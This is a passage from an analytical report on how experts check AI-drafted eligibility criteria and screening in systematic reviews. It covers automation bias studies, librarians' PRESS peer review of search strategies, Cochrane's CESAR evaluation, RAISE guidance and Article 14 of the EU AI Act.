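Experience in training seems to matter more than what people are told. Kupfer and colleagues cite several studies of simulated process control in which people who had seen the system fail during practice relied on it less later. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice about chest X-rays, proposes introducing users to a system in a similar way, through a library of selected test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. A screening tool could show new users a few flawed drafts of past criteria and the relevant studies each one excluded.

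Kupfer and colleagues suggest building errors into working systems and pointing them out when people overlook them. The tool might occasionally add a false rule to the draft criteria, or remove a correct one, and reveal the change as soon as the expert clicked "approve". This would keep experts alert and, over many reviews, measure how often they catch an error.

Nobody seems to have tried planting errors in eligibility criteria, and doing so has risks. An expert who finds the planted error might stop looking for real ones. The tool would also have to reliably remove the planted error before screening, or that error would exclude studies.

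### When people reject good advice or improve on the machine

Experts can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

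The physicians could have gained a great deal by accepting more of the model's output, although some may have asked it the wrong questions. Experts can also be prejudiced against AI output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments in which evaluators rated identical academic texts lower when the label attributed them to an AI. An expert who distrusts machine-written criteria in general may delete sensible rules along with bad ones, so a warning that lowers trust in all of them isn't necessarily an improvement.

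Clinical notes offer the most encouraging evidence for human review. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians substantially change the notes that AI drafts from their consultations and often correct details such as names and doses. *For the record* cites research in which human review of notes made with speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

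Those clinicians had usually attended the consultation or could compare the note with a recording, so they knew what it should contain. The expert who wrote a research question also has knowledge that the model lacks. But a consultation is over when someone checks the note, whereas many decisions about a review have yet to be made when the expert reads the draft.

A real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. The researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who hadn't. This suggests that doctors may copy AI less readily in practice than in laboratory experiments. However, similar notes could mean that the doctors ignored bad reports or that they agreed with good ones, and only the first would show that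 they resist automation bias.

### From single cases to one rule for thousands of papers

If experts caught the word "alone" as often as the doctors in these experiments avoided a wrong answer, the expected loss would range from about 6 to 16 of the 20 combination studies. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning repeated about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, which would mean losing 6 studies on average. Very experienced mammogram readers went wrong on 54.5% of the images with bad suggestions, which would mean losing 11, and inexperienced readers' error rate would mean losing 16. The experiments can't narrow this range for draft criteria, because the results depend so much on the task and on how tempting the error is.

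Some features of sign-off should make experts more careful than doctors in an experiment. The experts approve perhaps five rules instead of judging a long series of cases, they can take as long as they like, and the result affects their own work. Time alone may not help much, though. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, probably more than many experts would spend on a single criterion.

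Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. In the studies of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, between 20% and 50% of the advice was wrong, and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Several mistakes in one session can make people suspicious. Kupfer and colleagues note that automation bias tends to occur when a system rarely fails. An expert who has approved ten good drafts may therefore read the eleventh less carefully than any of these doctors did.

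The two tasks differ even more in the evidence available to the expert. A mammogram shows the abnormality whatever the AI suggests, so a radiologist who looks carefully has a chance to notice the mistake. An expert signing off on an eligibility rule doesn't see the studies that would contradict it, so some experts will miss a wrong rule even if they are vigilant and have no automation bias.

Doctors also usually get a chance to reconsider a wrong diagnosis, because the patient may fail to improve and come back. The physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients got feedback after every decision and still didn't question the labels. Reviewers get no feedback when a wrong criterion excludes a lithium study, unless somebody looks for the missing study.

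## How review teams and official guidance handle the check in practice

Librarians dealt with rules that silently exclude relevant papers long before language models began writing such rules. Before a review team screens anything, someone writes a search strategy, the combination of words and subject headings that determines which records a database returns. If the strategy for the lithium review included "bipolar depression" but not the older term "manic-depressive illness", the search could miss some older studies, and the team would never see them. One established safeguard is to have a second librarian check the strategy before the team runs it.

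### A checklist for somebody else's search

Librarians often do this check with PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), a checklist revised in 2015. *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know* reproduces its questions. The reviewer first considers whether the strategy matches the research question, whether it uses too many or too few of the PICO elements, and whether its concepts are too narrow or too broad. Technical questions, such as whether the searcher has used AND, OR and NOT correctly, come later.

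Several of these questions would work on the lithium draft almost unchanged. The word "alone" is "too narrow", and a reviewer looking for missing PICO elements might notice that no rule requires the patients to be depressed. Under PRESS, reviewers also check whether a NOT has removed records the team wanted, and the searcher is supposed to show the number of records for each line. These counts make it easy to notice a line that cuts 5,000 records to 200, even if its wording looks harmless.

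The PRESS reviewer didn't write the search strategy and often didn't write the research question either. This is a disadvantage when the question depends on knowledge of the field, but it can help expose vague terms, because an outsider may have to ask about a meaning that seems obvious to the person who wrote the question. The reviewer still starts from a finished strategy, so the draft can influence them just as the first nurse's calculation can influence the second.

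*PRISMA-S*, a guideline for reporting literature searches, asks authors to describe any peer review of their search. A team that skipped the review can still comply, because the guideline covers only documentation. It lists fewer errors among the main benefits of peer review and adds that review "may also increase" the number of relevant records found, but it gives no figure.

A PRESS check sometimes changes little. In *Tools for assessing health research partnership outcomes and impacts*, a second librarian's review led to one spelling correction. The team had already developed the strategy with a medical librarian and had another librarian review its main group of terms, so there may have been little left to fix. But a short list of corrections could also mean the reviewer didn't look closely, as it could for the coordinators who edited trial queries.

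Teams also skip the check when they are short of time. *How knowledge translation interventions involving health policy decision makers are evaluated*, the protocol for a review done as part of a PhD, reports that the team lacked the time and resources for a PRESS review before the search. An information specialist assessed the strategy after it had returned 6,261 records, and recommended changes such as adding more spelling variants and giving a record count for each line. The team used the advice to report the search more clearly and to plan future searches.

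A late check of eligibility criteria could be more useful than a late check of a search. Correcting a search can give people thousands of new records to screen by hand, whereas a model can quickly rescreen the existing records against corrected criteria. If an expert notices a problem with the word "alone" a week after sign-off, the screening can still be corrected if the team is willing to reopen work it thought was finished.

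### Errors in published search strategies

Published search strategies often contain errors, even though trained people wrote many of them. Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, found at least one error in 90.5% of 63 strategies from Cochrane reviews, and an error that could reduce recall in 82.5%. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, found errors in 92.7% of 137 strategies, and errors that affected recall in 78.1%.

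The totals partly depend on what counts as an error. Schoones (2020), who had worked on the reviews behind two of the strategies, objected in *Redundancy of terms is not an error but plays a positive role* that the repeated terms in those strategies were deliberate, because a searcher can't know in advance which term will find a crucial paper. Salvador-Olivan, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2020) agreed in *Response to "Redundancy of terms is not an error"* that extra terms help while someone is developing a search, but replied that they had judged the final published versions. Redundant terms don't change the results, so the figures for errors that affect recall matter more here, and they are still very high.

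An unnecessary eligibility criterion is riskier than an unnecessary search term. When a paper has to meet every criterion, an unnecessary one can only remove papers. Searchers join synonyms with OR, so an unnecessary term either adds records or changes nothing, and a librarian can reasonably leave a doubtful one in.

These error counts show that errors a specialist could see can get past the authors, the journal's reviewers and the editor. The right specialist may never see the manuscript. *Librarians and information specialists as methodological peer-reviewers* cites a survey of 291 librarians in which 78% had never been asked to review a systematic review for a journal, though more than half of those would have been willing. The error counts don't show whether PRESS works, because the 2006 study predates the checklist and neither study compared strategies that a second librarian had checked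 with unchecked ones.

### Search strategies written by language models

Researchers have also used PRESS to grade search strategies written by language models. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5, especially at choosing suitable subject headings. In an earlier test by another group, ChatGPT's searches had high precision but much lower recall than experts' searches. Guided step-by-step prompts raised the F1 score from 0.077 to 0.517.

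The typical faults resemble those in the lithium draft. Gong and colleagues cite a summary by Parisi and Sutton, who found that models added unjustified date limits, left out validated filters for finding randomised trials, and missed synonyms and clinical jargon. A busy reader might accept a limit to papers published since 2000, which would remove the lithium trials from 1974 and 1975.

Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. A PRESS score for a model's search strategy measures the quality of the draft, not how many of its faults a librarian would catch.

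### CESAR tests screening under existing criteria

Cochrane's CESAR study, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, is the largest effort to test AI tools in working reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had already used an automation tool, most often for screening. The biggest obstacle was that reviewers didn't know enough about how well a given tool performed.

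*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (CESAR; Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study modelled on the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments against one shared control group. Researchers can add new tools and drop poor ones under a single protocol, without starting again. The study covers 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It compares the usual method, in which two trained people work independently, with partly and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

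CESAR's tasks don't include drafting eligibility criteria. The reviews are updates, so human authors should already have written the criteria the tools will apply. CESAR can therefore show how well a tool screens using human-written criteria, as the test by Tang and colleagues did, but not what happens when an expert approves a machine's draft.

When Cochrane announced the two selected tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, it said it expected results in the latter part of the year, but none seem to have come out by early December 2026. It chose the two from 48 submissions, after a shortlist of nine that included Elicit. Cochrane based the selection on information from the developers rather than on real use, and it stresses that selection is not an endorsement.

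In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal relationship with either company. The study's fixed rules for dropping a tool offer some protection against a conflict of interest because they leave less room for judgement after the data are collected.

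For screening, CESAR drops a tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Gartlehner explains in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that reviewers haven't agreed on what counts as good enough, so the team drew on a survey of what people in the field expect. Three quarters of respondents wanted recall above the lower boundary.

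These thresholds would be a poor test of sign-off even if CESAR included drafted criteria. Suppose it covered ten reviews with equal numbers of relevant studies, and reviewers approved a rule like "lithium alone" in one of them. That review would have 80% recall. If the other nine had 100%, the average would be 98%, and the tool would pass easily.

CESAR's analysis of consequences would be more informative, because the team will check whether errors change meta-analysis results or reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is. Gartlehner says no earlier study of AI in reviews has measured this. Wrong criteria are more likely than scattered mistakes to cause such changes. A later version of CESAR could add drafting criteria as a fourth task, since its design allows new stages of the review.

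### What the guidance requires people to check

The main guidance for reviewers is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), three papers by more than 30 authors from organisations that produce reviews. Cochrane and three similar organisations support its aims in a joint position statement led by Flemyng (2025). *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of Cochrane's own methods group for rapid reviews, which simplify some steps to save time. Health economists have a separate reporting guideline, ELEVATE-GenAI, for research that uses language models.

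| Guidance | Check of the draft criteria | Check of the screening decisions | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | A person reads and corrects protocol text drafted by AI, which probably includes criteria | The team tests the tool's performance within the review | Yes, including steps to review, verify or override the output |
| Joint position statement | General human oversight only | A pilot, if the team is unsure about the tool | Yes, if AI makes or suggests judgements |
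| Rapid review statement | A person verifies all AI output, with no separate rule for criteria | A person verifies all AI output | Yes, including prompts and the extent of oversight |
| ELEVATE-GenAI | No separate rule | Authors assess the accuracy of the model's output | Yes |

RAISE comes closest to requiring sign-off. Its third paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, and Cochrane reproduces the definitions along with part of the table that applies them. Asking a language model to suggest research questions or draft a protocol falls under "human verification required", which typically means a person reads the whole output and amends it where necessary. The entries don't mention eligibility criteria, but a protocol normally contains them, so a team should probably treat machine-drafted criteria the same way.

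Screening falls under a different category, "requires validation within the review". Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, explain that verification means checking that a particular output is correct, while validation means establishing that the tool performs well enough for this review. Under RAISE, people therefore check the draft criteria by reading them, then measure how well the tool performs at screening.

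The measurement is the stronger check, but it may not reveal a mistake in the criteria. If the lithium team validates its tool against two reviewers who follow the approved rules, those reviewers will also exclude the combination studies, and the team may report recall of about 97% when the true figure is about 78%. To reveal the mistake, the validation would have to include people who judge papers against the research question itself.

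The rapid review statement is stricter about decisions. Gartlehner and colleagues tell authors not to automate any step fully and make a human reviewer responsible for verifying all AI output. If a person has to check every decision, automated screening saves almost no work. The group prefers to have one person screen the abstracts and then use AI to check the excluded ones for mistakes.

This would at least give people more chances to notice a bad rule. Someone who repeatedly sees lithium studies excluded because patients also took an antidepressant may start to wonder about the word "alone". But under the statement, people are expected to "thoughtfully apply inclusion criteria", which assumes the criteria are right.

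RAISE allows more automation. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and Lenkewitz) gives a teaching example on climate change and health in which a tool may screen abstracts by itself if its performance is acceptable, people can audit its decisions and it flags disagreements. Cochrane rapid review authors therefore face a stricter rule than RAISE alone would impose, even though the rapid review group also tells them to follow RAISE.

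The joint position statement is much less specific about oversight. It says authors should use AI "with human oversight", justify their choice of tool and remain responsible for the result. They may also need to pilot a tool they are unsure about within their own review. The statement doesn't specify who should oversee the tool, at which step, or what that person should look at. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reports that a 2024 statement from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the British health service, similarly emphasises transparency, rigour and human supervision.

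A team could satisfy a requirement for human review by having an expert read five rules and click "approve". In experiments, radiologists and other doctors often repeated wrong machine advice in their own field, so an expert's approval does little to guarantee that the rules are correct.

RAISE includes questions that a team should settle before it adopts a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz ask whether the tool's purpose matches the team's task, whether the level of human oversight is appropriate and whether someone has validated the tool in a relevant context. They advise teams to consider not using a tool if people can't audit its output, or if there are concerns about performance claims that come only from the developer.

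These questions are harder to answer for a tool that also writes the criteria. Elicit's newer recall figures apply to criteria that people wrote, so by the RAISE test, a team that has Elicit write criteria from a typed question should look for other evidence. The closest evidence is Elicit's own 2025 audit, in which nobody checked the criteria.

Even detailed proposals for human review tend to concentrate on the system's decisions. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) respond to Quicker, a system that breaks down a clinical question, finds studies and drafts a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes. They propose a short checklist for human reviewers that includes confirming the eligibility of a sample of borderline studies. It doesn't include checking how the system interpreted the question, although every later step depends on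 that interpretation. They acknowledge that they haven't tested their proposals.

Advice from a vendor has the same gap. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* goes through a review stage by stage to show how the company's tools fit RAISE. For screening, the company advises that experts either verify every decision or validate the tool as adequate. The list begins with the search and moves straight to screening, with no separate stage for writing the criteria, so a customer could follow all of it without anyone checking the criteria. The company has an interest in the result and warns that this is only its own reading of RAISE.

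### What the team has to write down

Under the joint position statement, authors should declare AI use that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study is eligible. This clearly covers automated screening. It should also cover drafting the criteria, since they determine which papers are eligible. But an author might see drafting as help with writing, and the statement generally doesn't require authors to list AI that only improved spelling, grammar or structure.

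When authors declare that they used AI, Flemyng asks them to name the tool, version and date, give evidence that it suits the review and describe any steps they took to verify its output. The statement also provides a template for the protocol. Thomas and Hair present a newer version of the template that adds a line for the degree of human oversight, such as steps to "review, verify, or override" what the AI produced. The addition is useful, but a team could truthfully write "an expert reviewed and approved the criteria" even if the expert spent only ten seconds on them.

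Readers who see only the approved list will assume that the team chose to require lithium alone. If they can compare it with the research question and the model's first draft, they can see that the model introduced this requirement and the expert left it in. Flemyng already asks authors to publish inputs and outputs where practical, and the draft criteria are an output. Zhang and Fu want teams to log inclusion decisions and how people validated them.

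Publishing both versions would also provide some of the evidence this field lacks, because researchers could count how often experts edit drafts and see which rules they change. Like the log of coordinators' edits, these counts wouldn't show how many errors people missed. To find those, someone would have to judge the approved criteria independently against the research question. A librarian with a version of the PRESS checklist would be well placed to do this.

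### What the EU AI Act says about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act is the one law in this area that names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

A screening company could probably meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a notice, some training and an override button. In the recruitment experiment, people warned about errors checked more pages but didn't clearly choose better applicants. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

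The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not literature screening. The Act also exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research. It's debatable whether a commercial product like Elicit fits that exemption, but Article 14 doesn't apply either way while literature screening is off the high-risk list.

The rules are less clear for software that selects patients for a trial. The high-risk list includes emergency triage and decisions by public authorities on access to healthcare, but not recruitment for research. A patient-matching tool could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under European law. Whether it is a medical device depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A program that only searches records for possible participants may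 not count as one, while a program that also guides their treatment is more likely to.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 14 to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company that sells patient-matching software as a medical device needs to check which dates are now in force, but a team that screens papers doesn't, because Article 14 doesn't cover its work.
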